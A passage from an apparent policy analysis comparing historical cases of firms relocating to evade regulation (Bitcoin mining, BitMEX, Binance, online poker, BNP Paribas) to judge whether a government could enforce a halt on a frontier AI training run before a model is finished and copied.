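| Case | What moved abroad | Remaining tie to the regulating state | Time until enforcement took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Machines, the first within about two months | Little, once the machines had left | Weeks in China, though incomplete; none abroad |
| BitMEX | The legal address, but not the customers | American customers, offices and founders | 5 years from the sham withdrawal to charges |
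| Binance | The legal address, but not the customers | American customers | About 4 years from the announced withdrawal to the plea |
| Online poker | Little; the companies were already abroad | American players and banks | 4.5 years from the payment law to charges |
| Stem-cell research | A few scientists and some of the work | Jobs, colleagues and other funding | Immediate, through federal grants |
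| Eurodollars | Deposits and lending, over many years | Parent banks and dollar clearing | Officials mostly tolerated the market |
| BNP Paribas | Nothing; the bank was foreign | Dollar clearing | 10 years from the earliest conduct to the plea |

Companies in these cases tended to either obey almost at once or resist for years. PartyGaming left the American market on the day the president signed the law, much as Anthropic switched off its models within hours in June 2026. BitMEX, Binance and PokerStars resisted, and the United States took four or five years to bring each of them to court. A developer could finish the 58-day run in the earlier example 25 times in four years.

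Prosecutors in those cases could take their time, because they were collecting evidence for criminal trials and a few more months of illegal poker did no great damage. The delays are therefore longer than a halt would involve. A government that feared a catastrophe would start with blocking sanctions, which can take effect the same day. But a case against a defiant company would have to move many times faster than these did to affect the run.

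AI hardware is easier for a regulator to control than mining hardware. A miner could restart with a single machine in a shed, and China let the machines leave because it wanted to get rid of mining. An American government enforcing a halt could use export controls to keep the chips in the country. Frontier training also needs thousands of scarce chips working together, and a site with the 20,000 in the earlier example uses so much power that it is hard to hide from a host government that wants to find it. The survival of mining in China is therefore weak evidence that a frontier training run could survive a determined effort to stop it at home.

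Control over payments also helps regulators, though it works more slowly. The United States used it successfully against bookmakers, exchanges and banks because they had to move money every day. An AI developer pays a few suppliers large sums for a training run, perhaps in advance, so officials would have fewer payments to block and less time to block them. Longer projects depend more on banks, as HavenCo found even on its own platform at sea.

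Late enforcement is less effective against an AI developer than it was against Binance, because model weights can be copied. When the authorities reached Binance, they could appoint a monitor and make the business follow the rules from then on. If a developer has already finished and copied a model, a guilty plea does not remove the copies, just as export controls could not recall encryption software after it had spread. A few weeks' delay in enforcement does little harm when the problem is an unlicensed casino, but it could defeat the purpose of a halt order if the developer finishes and copies the model in that time.

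All of these cases are famous, so they are not a representative sample. A company that quietly drops a project after a regulator's letter is not indicted, so the record makes defiance look more common than it is. Operators who moved abroad and were never caught may also be missing, which would bias the record in the opposite direction. The cases above therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that a developer would flee. The Cambridge mining data and the stem-cell studies are better guides because they try to count a whole field, including those who stayed. Both found that activity fell sharply after the rule changed and then recovered, within six months for mining and within a few years for stem cells.
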